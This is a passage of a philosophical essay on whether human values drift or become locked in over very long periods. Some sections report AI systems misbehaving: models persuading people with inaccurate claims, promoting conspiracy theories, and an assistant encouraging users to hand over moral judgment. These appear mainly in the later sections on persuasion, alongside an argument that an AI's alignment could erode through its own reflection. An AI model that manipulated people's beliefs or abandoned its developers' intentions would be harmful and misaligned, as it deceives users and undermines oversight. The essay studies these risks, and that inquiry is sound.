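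Anderson's account supplies a third reply, since she judges a change by how it came about, without assuming that the result was right. The objector can say that listening to excluded people is a modern value, but slaveholders also thought that a judge should hear both sides of a dispute, and they made an exception where it suited them.

These replies defend particular changes better than they defend the whole trend. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even if the process behind past improvements was reliable, it may not produce those still needed. Much past progress happened because people who suffered injustice organized, protested and went on strike, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

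### Whether drift is a loss

Some people think there is nothing to fear from drift. In *Let Values Drift* (2019), Gordon Seidoh Worley argued that people worry about it because they are attached to their present values and fear impermanence. In his view, people's values come from the conditions they live in, and if those conditions change, people will develop values that suit the new conditions. Hanson would dispute this last claim because he thinks values no longer adapt in this way.

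The argument also applies to every value, since every value has causes that could have been different. A woman who learns that her compassion is an accident of evolution will not usually conclude that torture is acceptable. If she cares about animals themselves, and not just about being a caring person, she can reasonably regret a future in which nobody minds their suffering.

She may be much more relaxed about other things, happy for her great-grandchildren to love different music and keep different holidays, but still horrified if they enjoyed watching dogs fight. She might hesitate to impose her views even on serious matters, since an ancestor with the power to make the valley's values permanent might have preserved some that she now finds cruel.

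For a moral realist, the harm that drift does depends on how good present values are. Random changes will usually make a nearly correct view worse, but are more likely to improve a badly mistaken one.

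## Reflectors who live for millennia, copy themselves or modify themselves

If the people who began a long reflection lived to its end, nobody would have to learn the original values secondhand. Medicine alone would probably not keep many of them alive that long. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a person who no longer ages but has the same yearly risk of death as a 30-year-old American. She would have a 27 percent chance of living 1,000 years and a 0.00022 percent chance of living 10,000. At that rate, about 22,000 of the ten billion people in MacAskill's picture would live to the end of a 10,000-year debate.

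A mind running on a computer could survive most accidents, and might fit 10,000 years of reflection into far fewer calendar years. *Uploading* means scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it. Nobody can do this yet, and philosophers disagree about whether the simulation would be conscious. If it worked, a fast computer could run the mind faster than a living brain does. At 1,000 times human speed, ten calendar years would contain 10,000 years of *subjective time*, which is time as the mind experiences it.

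Suppose Mara uploads herself at that speed in order to reflect. A calendar month lasts her 83 years. If a friend outside takes a minute to answer her question, she waits almost 17 hours. She will soon talk almost entirely with other fast minds or with herself, so she will have a great many thoughts for each piece of outside news that might correct them.

### Whether the person who finishes is the person who began

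In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the philosopher David Lewis discussed Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. As Harold Noonan describes the case in *Personal Identity*, Methuselah at 900 has none of the memories, ambitions or character traits he had at 24, although he never changed much in any one year. Lewis wrote that for such a man "the fading out of personal identity looms large as a fact of life". Lewis wanted a theory on which Methuselah literally becomes a different person after about 150 years.

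Parfit defines two psychological relations in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, and a reflector who lives for millennia could have one without the other. *Connectedness* consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of sufficiently strong links. Methuselah at 900 is continuous with his younger self but no longer connected to him. According to *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001), standard psychological theories of identity require only continuity, whereas Lewis also required connectedness.

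*Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis 1983) defines a person as a largest possible collection of life stages that all stand in the right mental relation to each other. If these mental connections lasted exactly 150 years, every 150-year stretch of Methuselah's life would be a person. A 900-year life would contain 751 such people, and a year in the middle would belong to 150 of them at once. Noonan points out that anyone who accepts Lewis's verdict on Methuselah must accept that two people sometimes share a body and think the same thoughts.

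Parfit thinks the number of people matters less than how much of the earlier person is left. He argues that it can be rational to care less about one's distant future because fewer of one's present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted by Big Questions Online, imagines a similar case in which his values change. He starts to lose his compassion at around age 300 and is completely self-absorbed by 500. Kagan says he doesn't care what happens to the man he would be at 969.

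Parfit and Kagan are discussing concern, and a person can trust someone's judgment without feeling concern for them. If Mara is looking for moral truth, a stranger's proof would be about as good as her own. But idealizing subjectivists hold that her idealized attitudes make things valuable for her, so they need to explain why the attitudes of the mind at the end determine what is valuable for the woman at the beginning. Rosati raised this difficulty about a rebuilt self, but ordinary change over a long enough time could raise it too.

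A subjectivist could reply that continuity is enough, because each Mara inherits her authority from the one before. Noonan compares Methuselah to a nation that changes its language and customs gradually over a thousand years, and people do hold nations to old treaties. But then a distant descendant who inherited Mara's values through an unbroken chain of teaching might have almost as good a claim to speak for her, and living through the whole reflection would give Mara less of an advantage than it seemed to.

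How much of the original Mara would remain depends heavily on how much she keeps each year. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest multiplying the strengths of the links in a chain, so small yearly losses compound, as losses do when parents pass values to children. The table shows how strong the link to the original Mara would be if nothing survived by another route.

| Kept each year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
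|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nothing |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An uploaded mind might even choose to forget. Mara this year has a reason to want next year's Mara to remember her. But if next year's Mara cares mainly about her own future, she has no such reason to preserve memories of an earlier self. Gustafsson and Kosonen suspect she would delete old memories to make room for more useful knowledge.

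In the table, every part of a mind is equally likely to be lost. But Mara could forget every day she spent in the monastery and still be patient, and she could take special care to preserve a few central values. She might then keep a conviction for thousands of years after forgetting why she adopted it, and find it hard to tell whether her reason was good.

### Minds that become less flexible

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of uploaded workers, Hanson conjectures that minds become less flexible as they gain experience. He compares them to large software systems, which become harder to change as programmers adapt them to one task after another. Old uploads would eventually lose their jobs to younger ones who could still learn new ways of working.

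If the same is true of values, Mara might change a great deal in her first few centuries and very little afterwards. Her early experiences would then have a lasting influence, as the first few pupils do in Pólya's urn. Even the best argument she had ever heard might have no effect if she first heard it in year 6,000.

Nobody has observed a mind with a thousand years of experience, so this section extrapolates from human lifetimes and software. Some of old people's rigidity may come from aging tissue, which a simulation wouldn't have to imitate. If learning itself causes the rigidity, Mara could go back to a recording of herself at 30, but she would lose everything she had learned since.

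### Copies

Lewis discusses a similar arrangement from a science-fiction novel, a kind of insurance in which a company periodically records a customer's mind and, if she dies in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis distinguishes two desires that people about to divide could have, a weak one that at least one of them survives and a strong one that they all do. The insurance satisfies only the weak desire.

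People could have similar desires about values. If Mara makes a thousand copies of herself and sends them to reflect separately, she can easily ensure that at least one stays compassionate by storing one and never running it. It is much harder to ensure that none becomes cruel, and this may matter more to everyone else.

Agreement among the thousand copies would also be weaker evidence than it looked, because they would share every blind spot Mara had on the day of the scan. Strangers who reached the same conclusion would at least have started from different places.

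Copies could also multiply for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. Gustafsson and Kosonen defend the view that, if a person stands in the relation that matters to several future copies, the good in all their lives counts towards what is good for her. On this view, two copies with three happy years each are better for her than one with four. Each copy has the same reason to make more copies. Suppose one branch of Maras finds this convincing and doubles every year, while another has doubts and doubles every two years. After 20 years the first branch will be 1,024 times as large as the second, and it will win any vote in which each copy's vote counts equally.

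### How an early accident could become permanent

Mental rigidity would stop reflection by accident, but people could also stop it on purpose. In his Forethought essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill compares history, which has so far been in constant flux, to a roulette ball that bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Rulers have always died, and they could not control the next generation's values or what later officials did with their institutions. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove these limits. He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

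His mechanism of *strong self-modification* requires only one person. Someone who could edit her own beliefs and preferences precisely could make some of them permanent. A religious zealot might choose to be certain of his faith whatever the evidence, and a party member might prove her loyalty by making it permanent. A community might press everyone to adopt a permanent horror of the opinions it condemns. Some preferences would also include a wish for their own continuation, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to go on having that wish. If Mara edits herself in a year when she happens to admire such a teacher, she could fix in a single edit an admiration that might otherwise have faded, whereas Gandhi lost his pacifism through a long series of pills.

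Immortality could let whoever holds power when aging ends keep it indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, he thinks, such a regime could last indefinitely. This assumes that the copies would cooperate. Stalin distrusted his colleagues and had many of them killed, and each copy would inherit both that distrust and the wish to be in charge himself. Copies of someone devoted to a cause would be more likely to share a goal than copies of someone who mainly wanted power for himself.

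The example also assumes that a ruler who stays alive keeps his values, but Methuselah's values changed. MacAskill answers that digital minds could keep exactly the same values for millions of years. That is possible, but a ruler would have to want it and give up learning anything that might change his mind. MacAskill grants that a dictator might reflect or hand over power, but thinks this is less likely than in an open society because a dictator need never listen to anyone who disagrees.

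People who don't want to live forever could design their successors instead. Most future minds may be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to do the same for their children. The moral views that prevailed when this became possible could then pass unchanged to every later generation. A dictator could design citizens to be loyal from the start and would not need to spy on them. MacAskill has a subtler worry, that moral progress could also end in a free society. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress also depends on new people starting afresh, well-meaning parents could end it by making sure their children agree with them.

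The technology would not force parents to pass on their dogmas. Many parents today hope their children will think for themselves, and MacAskill's definition of values includes instructions for how those values should change. A generation could therefore pass on its open-mindedness as accurately as its dogmas. The danger depends on how many people would choose to pass on dogmas and how much power they would have.

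The most elaborate mechanism is an institution run by AI, which MacAskill takes from Finnveden and colleagues. A dominant government would train an AI to understand a constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would give the AI control of the army and police, and store copies in several places. The working AIs would keep learning, so officials could reload the original to check that their successors still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Any mistake the institution's founders made would persist for as long as someone consulted the original AI.

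But the stored original would know nothing about the centuries since the founding. Before it could rule on whether some new kind of mind had a right to vote, somebody would have to explain that history and what these minds were. Whoever wrote the briefing could influence the ruling, just as the chairman of the valley's assembly could influence the result by setting the order of votes. So a stored original can preserve a goal exactly without guaranteeing how later officials will apply it.

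All of these arrangements would last longer with fewer disruptions. MacAskill suggests that a society that had already made every important invention would face no more upheavals from new technology, and that a single world power would have no rivals. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settled first could hold their territory indefinitely. That would fix who owned what, though owners could still change their minds about what to do with it.

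A group might not need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill uses *lock-in escape velocity* for the point at which rulers can use each period of secure power to obtain a longer one. For example, a world government might use ten secure years to obtain another 20, then use those to obtain another 40, with each period twice as long as the last. If it has a 95 percent chance of surviving each period, it has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which total 10,230 years. If the risk instead stayed at 5 percent per decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 0.6 percent.

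The argument therefore requires rulers to keep halving their yearly risk, and the early halvings seem the least certain. MacAskill expects these early halvings to coincide with an explosion of new technologies and ideologies, when rulers would have the most reason to tighten control but would also face the most surprises.

His historical evidence that people would try is strong. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. The example also shows how badly such attempts used to work. But Mary's settlement collapsed because she died and a successor with other beliefs took over, which gives us little reason to expect the same failure from rulers who could avoid dying or design their successors.

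### Whether an AI's values would survive its own reflection

An AI can guard a constitution only if its own goal stays fixed. Researchers call an AI *aligned* if it reliably pursues what people intend it to, and most present methods aim to make bad behavior rarer in the situations it is likely to meet. Success at this doesn't show what the AI would value after examining its own values for a long time. One argument that its alignment might not last has four steps:

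1. To finish long and difficult tasks, an AI must notice when an approach is failing and return to the larger goal.
2. This skill is useful in almost every task, so training will probably make it very general.
3. A general version of the skill will eventually lead the AI to reconsider why it follows people's instructions at all.
4. Its values will conflict in places, and resolving the conflicts could give it values that nobody intended.

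Suppose a man asks an AI to tell his dying mother that her lost dog has come home, when it hasn't. The AI cannot be both helpful to him and honest with her. If it resolves this conflict by adopting a general principle and applies it everywhere, the result could depend on small differences in how strongly training had instilled each value. People must resolve such conflicts too, but their shared psychology, which an AI might lack, may keep their conclusions within familiar limits.

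Developers could try to stop the AI from thinking about such questions. That might make it worse at long tasks, which require the same skill, and it would rule the AI out as a partner in moral reflection.

All four steps have to hold, so if each had an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole argument would have a 41 percent chance of holding. People are a counterexample to the third step, since a surgeon may change her technique mid-operation and never ask whether she should have become a surgeon. A defender can reply that most careers never fail badly enough to raise that question, whereas an AI working on very hard problems would fail often. Even if the argument is right, an AI that abandoned its developers' intentions would not necessarily be corrupt by every standard, because those intentions might be mistaken.

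Direct evidence is scarce. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) measured how the answers of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and LLaMA-3-8B changed under pressure. They began with ordinary ethical questions, such as how to resolve a dispute at work fairly. Another language model rewrote each question to add pressures such as urgency, deception or a conflict of interest. For example, the user now had five minutes to decide, and one of the people in the dispute was a close friend. Each further round added another pressure to the conversation.

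Jamshidi and colleagues scored every answer for toxic language, unsafe advice, refusals and signs of explicit reasoning, and defined drift as the distance between the scores from consecutive rounds. They report that drift accumulated in all three models, fastest in DeepSeek-v3 and slowest in LLaMA-3-8B. Answers that began with a robustness score below about 0.4 out of 1 deteriorated quickly under pressure, while those above 0.7 stayed fairly stable.

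These results reveal little about reflection. The formula for accumulated drift adds up the size of every change, so the total can never fall, even if a model changes its answer and then changes it back. The paper's tables have algebraic symbols where the measurements should be, so readers can see how the models rank but not how much they differ. Much of the scoring is done by matching words and phrases, including 24 patterns of unsafe advice. All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old.

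The finding most relevant to reflection is that answers with more explicit reasoning were more robust. But the researchers measured reasoning by counting expressions such as "because" and "therefore", which a model can also use in bad arguments. The pressure also came from an imagined user trying to push the model off course, whereas a mind reflecting on its own values might change them without outside pressure. To test for that, researchers could give a current model conflicts among its own values, let it work on them undisturbed for hundreds of rounds, and then check whether it still gives the same answers to ordinary questions.

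## Arguments and experiences that persuade without justifying

Researchers put language models under pressure to see how their answers change. In 2018, Wei Dai asked the same question about people, starting from two well-known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. A system that learns from examples can fail on inputs unlike those it learned from, as when a driving program trained only on dry roads misreads a snowy one. It can also fail on an *adversarial example*, an input designed to fool it. An attacker can make an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich by changing the picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

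Dai argued that human value judgments probably have both weaknesses, because people formed them in a narrow range of situations. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious, and the player wonders whether she may switch it off. Her intuitions were formed without any experience of such a case. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default either, because if switching it off is right, she is wasting resources that could do more good elsewhere.

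Dai had previously thought of bad human judgments as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The analogy with adversarial examples suggested a worse possibility, that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, with bad judgments all around it and no clear boundary. Dai thought many ineffective charities might be everyday adversarial examples, appealing to the part of the mind that estimates how much good a person is doing.

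### Accidental and deliberate corruption

Dai's first worry was that AI systems could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. They might give people new powers faster than anyone could learn to use them well, or invent pleasures far more addictive than video games. When asked, they might also produce moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

Searching for good arguments could make this more likely. Suppose that one argument in a thousand is a trick that persuades almost everyone whatever its conclusion, and that no honest argument persuades as many people. An AI that picked arguments at random would use a trick one time in a thousand. An AI that considered 10,000 arguments and picked the most persuasive would almost always use one, even if its developers only wanted it to be convincing. The danger depends on whether such tricks exist, which the analogy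 with image classifiers can't establish.

The second worry was that people could use AI to deliberately manipulate each other's values for their own benefit. Dai thought that attackers would have an advantage because AI is good at learning to do what its trainers can measure, and attackers can easily check whether a target has adopted the new values or become more useful to them. A defender would need an AI that could tell manipulation from useful information, and philosophers can't agree on how to do that even for the egoist novel or the bliss machine. She could refuse all outside contact, including with friends who might be repeating what an AI had told them, but she would lose the conversations that help people improve their values.

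Certainty gives zealots a further advantage, because they can tell their AIs to block every message that might change their minds without losing anything they care about. Someone who suspects that her values are mistaken can't do this, since she needs to hear the arguments that might correct them.

One commenter thought that an AI with good values would foresee all this and avoid corrupting anyone. Dai answered that many users might not care about the problem, and their AIs might not either. Even a careful AI would face choices it couldn't make without learning more about its user's values, and it might not know how to ask about them without influencing the answer.

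### Whether people would notice

One of several AI researchers who discussed the analogy with Dai thought it was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and often know when a question is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it has learned. Dai replied that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but would often be wrong along the way. Perhaps only the few people especially good at it would ever reach them.

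Intuition and argument might also check each other. If a grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, most people will rightly feel that something is wrong. Dai agreed that the confusion people feel in such cases is a useful warning. But wishful thinking can mislead both intuition and argument in the same direction, one can override the other, and a confused person still has to decide what to do. Human persuaders, such as cult leaders, already get past both sometimes. Machine learning offers a discouraging parallel, where adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others with a different design, so combining several classifiers adds little protection. But intuition and argument may differ more than two classifiers do.

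Another commenter doubted that values could fail in this way. A classifier that calls a bus an ostrich is wrong about the bus, but it is less clear what a person's values could be wrong about. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations. If someone persuaded him to prefer one, he thought they would probably have changed his beliefs about it rather than his values. Dai had no definitive answer, but pointed out that a value someone learned as a child, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking her brain. Dai thought random judgments about alien situations were more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. A moral realist can give a simpler answer, that such judgments are wrong when they are false.

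A third commenter argued that if people can never identify the cases in which their values misfire, nobody can solve the problem, and that if they can, their complete values were never vulnerable. But people often recognize a mistake only years later, or when a friend points it out. A man who gives his savings to a cult and regrets it after leaving was vulnerable when he joined, and somebody could have helped him.

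### Hazards inside a reflection procedure

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor raises similar worries about an imagined retreat for reflection, a comfortable place with an AI adviser and virtual-reality experiments. One of the possible failures he lists is an *addiction trap*. Someone like Mara might ask for a simulation to help her compare kinds of pleasure and pain, then spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget many of her ideals.

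An *unfairly persuasive argument* would change a person's ideals by exploiting some quirk of the human mind. Gloor's term also covers sequences of experiences that do this. He imagines a candy, borrowed from the Narnia stories, so delicious that many people who taste it would give up all their other values for more. They might feel convinced of a morality centered on candy, but an observer would think something had gone wrong.

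A rule against overwhelming experiences would prevent this, but it would also exclude some valuable lessons. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding until he volunteered to undergo it, then quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, so it is hard to say exactly what he learned. But unlike tasting the candy, being waterboarded gave him experience of the practice he had been judging, and it didn't make him stop caring about anything else. People who taste the candy learn how good it is, but this doesn't explain why their friends should no longer matter to them.

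Gloor also worries about attackers who simulate a person's reflection to influence its outcome. An attacker with an accurate simulation of Mara, for example, could try thousands of arguments on it and use only the most effective one on her. The attacker could then measure success, as Dai described, without Mara knowing that anyone had tried.

Her own adviser could influence her too. Gloor doubts that any adviser can be completely neutral, since it has to choose how to word its answers, and it might wrongly think it knew her values better than she did. The strangeness of the retreat could also lead her to pick values impulsively just to finish. Gloor thinks people could avoid all these hazards in theory but might find it difficult in practice.

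### What AI can already persuade people to believe

Nobody has tested an argument like the candy, but researchers now have good evidence about how well AI changes people's opinions in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved about nine points towards the position the AI argued for.

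The researchers gave the models eight strategies. The most effective, offering as many facts and as much evidence as possible, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. People were therefore responding mostly to what looked like ordinary argument, not to personal weaknesses that the AI had found.

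Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive conditions. For example, 62 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it used the information strategy, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

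They also tried a small version of the search that worried Dai. They trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the persuader draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. With open models, this moved opinion by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The false claims may have been a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

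Newer models can persuade people better than experts can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare and to win. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

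Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Listeners' sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Perhaps people treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be a poor reason to change their minds. Alternatively, each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include something that matters to the listener. The data are consistent with all three explanations.

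When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This limits what a manipulator could achieve in one conversation, but people reflecting with AI advisers would have many conversations, and it is still unknown whether the effects would add up. These studies also concern opinions about policy, which may be easier to change than a person's basic values.

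### Whether the truth has an advantage

If true conclusions were much easier to argue for than false ones, people who listened to persuasive machines would still tend to reach true conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, on a 100-point scale, in three of the four experiments, which used GPT-4o.

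| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two versions, the AI was almost as indiscriminate as Bob, who can convince people of anything. The truth did have one advantage when the AI had no safeguards, since 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Yet people thought the AI's arguments were stronger and its manner more collaborative when it was promoting a theory.

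Telling the AI to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by about two-thirds and hardly affected its power to correct. But the AI given this instruction still raised belief in the theories by almost five points, so an AI can mislead people somewhat while saying mostly true things. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

The false beliefs were also easy to correct. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation with the AI, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation in which the AI rebutted its own false claims. In the first experiment, these corrections left average belief almost six points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but Costello and colleagues never followed an honest conversation with a misleading one, so people may have recognized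 the better argument or may have believed whichever argument they heard last. Learning that the AI had misled them also gave them a good reason to reconsider.

AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when there are few facts to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who suspected a conspiracy within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking to an AI lowered their belief by about seven points more than an unrelated conversation did, and about six points more than reading a list of the known facts did.

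After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often stressed how much was still uncertain and asked people what would count for or against their suspicions. This kind of persuasion could help someone judge the next case better. In a survey about a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the AI about the first were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death found no effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, though general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower.

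But the researchers had told the AI which way to argue. It could use the same patient questions to calm people's suspicions about a real conspiracy.

### Handing moral judgment to an AI

Outside experiments, an AI may not need to persuade anyone, because people ask it what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time of the study.

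They wanted to know, among other things, how often an AI distorts people's value judgments, meaning that it leads them to make judgments that are not true to their own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might give in to unnoticed pressure from an AI and decide that economic needs should come first. A transcript seldom reveals what a person's real values are, so the researchers looked for the *potential* for distortion, using this scale:

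| Level | Sign in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI for value judgments, such as whether they are a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment, for example by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance |

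Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort people's actions or their beliefs about reality. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for value distortion, nearly all users had asked for a moral judgment, often about a partner or their own behavior. They rarely disagreed with the answer. In some of these conversations, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

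Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had clearly become distorted. They did find that users regretted an action in about one conversation in 5,500, for example sending a message that Claude had written and then feeling "it wasn't me". But they could detect distorted values only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed might not regret anything.

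The scale also measures how much people defer to an AI rather than how far the AI changes their values. A user who came across one brilliant argument for egoism in a conversation, and never asked for a verdict, might not register on the scale. Someone who asked for moral advice every day and received good advice could score as severe.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes favored responses with more of this potential. Developers who use such ratings to train an assistant could therefore unintentionally teach it to take over people's moral judgment, which is a mild version of Dai's first worry.

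## Memetic and ideological capture of a population

After an AI persuades one person of an idea, its spread depends on how readily that person passes it on and how well it withstands the doubts of those who hear it. Over many generations, these qualities could matter more than whether the idea is true.

### Ideas that spread well

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a recipe or a belief, that spreads as people copy it from one another. People change memes as they repeat them, and the versions they repeat most become common, much as genes do if they help their carriers reproduce. A belief may spread because it is true or useful, but also because it is frightening, easy to remember or hard to argue against. Dawkins concluded that a meme could spread while harming the people who held it, as a virus can.

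Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, worked out in more detail why people copy some things and not others. *What makes weird beliefs thrive?* (Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci, 2014) describes three of these *transmission biases*. People tend to copy prestigious individuals and adopt whatever most people around them believe, and they find some ideas easier to grasp and remember than others. The idea of a ghost, for example, is memorable because a ghost has a person's memories and wishes but can walk through walls. An omnipotent tree that exists only when nobody prays to it breaks too many expectations, so people forget it.

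Selection of this kind can also favor the truth. Boudry and colleagues argue that science works because its institutions strengthen the influence of evidence and weaken other influences. Scientists rarely refute their own theories, but their rivals are willing to. As a result, people have come to accept counterintuitive ideas, such as that solid objects are mostly empty space. The ideas that spread in a long reflection would likewise depend on what its institutions rewarded.

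### How a belief protects itself

A belief that spreads quickly may also collapse quickly once people notice that it is wrong. Beliefs that last often come with a way of handling objections. A chapter that Boudry wrote with Johan Braeckman in *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) uses failed prophecy as its main example. Jehovah's Witnesses have several times expected events that outsiders think never happened, but the prophecies were vague enough that believers could later match them to something that did. Some parapsychologists explain failed experiments by saying that skeptical observers disturb psychic powers.

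Such defenses can arise without anyone cynically inventing them. When a prophecy fails, members of the group suggest explanations and keep the one that satisfies them best. Groups that can't find a satisfying explanation break up, so the strange beliefs that survive to be studied are mostly well defended.

A community can also protect a belief by discrediting anyone who might challenge it. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. Members of an *epistemic bubble* don't hear the other side, perhaps because all their news comes from friends who agree with them. Members of an *echo chamber* may hear the other side constantly, but they have learned to regard outsiders as dishonest or malicious. Supplying the missing information can end a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen the belief, since the members expected their enemies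 to say such things.

The doctrine that captured the valley produces an echo chamber because believers take every objection as evidence that the objector is cruel, which gives them a reason to punish doubt. A child who grows up there may be reasoning quite well when she trusts the people who have always been kind to her and distrusts those who, as far as she can tell, are cruel.

*On Epistemic Black Holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2023) discusses an extreme case, belief systems about intelligent agents who deliberately hide from investigators. Suppose villagers suspect that somebody is poisoning their wells, and they organize a search that would catch nine out of ten poisoners. If the search finds nothing, they should divide the odds that there is a poisoner by ten. But if they suspect a poisoner who can hide perfectly, they should expect to find nothing whether or not he exists, so neither this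 search nor any later one should change the odds.

This protection has a weakness, which Boudry and Hofhuis call a problem of arbitrariness. If a failed search isn't evidence against a hidden poisoner, it isn't evidence against a secret society of bakers or a vengeful river spirit either. A careful villager would have to divide her suspicion among all the culprits who could hide perfectly, leaving very little for any one of them. The belief survives because people usually consider only the culprit their neighbors talk about.

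Distrust of outsiders can be reasonable. Astronomers pay little attention to people who think the earth is flat, and most societies won't give a defender of slavery much of a hearing. Astronomers can show a doubter that their eclipse predictions come true, but Nguyen suggests in a footnote that there might be no empirical method for showing whether a supposed moral expert really is one. If so, a moral doctrine may not need to explain away contrary evidence, because no observation could contradict it. Capture would then be harder to recognize in ethics than in medicine, both from inside and from outside.

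### The European witch persecutions

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people accused of serving the Devil as witches. *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) uses these persecutions to argue that a set of beliefs can develop features that help it spread, even though nobody planned them and hardly anyone benefits.

Europeans had long believed in harmful magic, demons and secret meetings of heretics. During the 15th century, people in the western Alps began to combine these beliefs into what historians call the *cumulative concept of witchcraft*. Each part helped keep trials going.

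| Belief | Effect on the persecutions |
|---|---|
| The Devil gives witches the power to cause hail, disease and the death of livestock | Almost any misfortune could start an investigation |
| Witches gather at night for a *sabbat* to worship the Devil | Every suspect must have seen other witches and could name them |
| Witches can fly to distant sabbats | The people they named could live in other towns |
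| Witchcraft is an exceptional crime that justifies exceptional methods | Judges could torture suspects freely, so suspects confessed |

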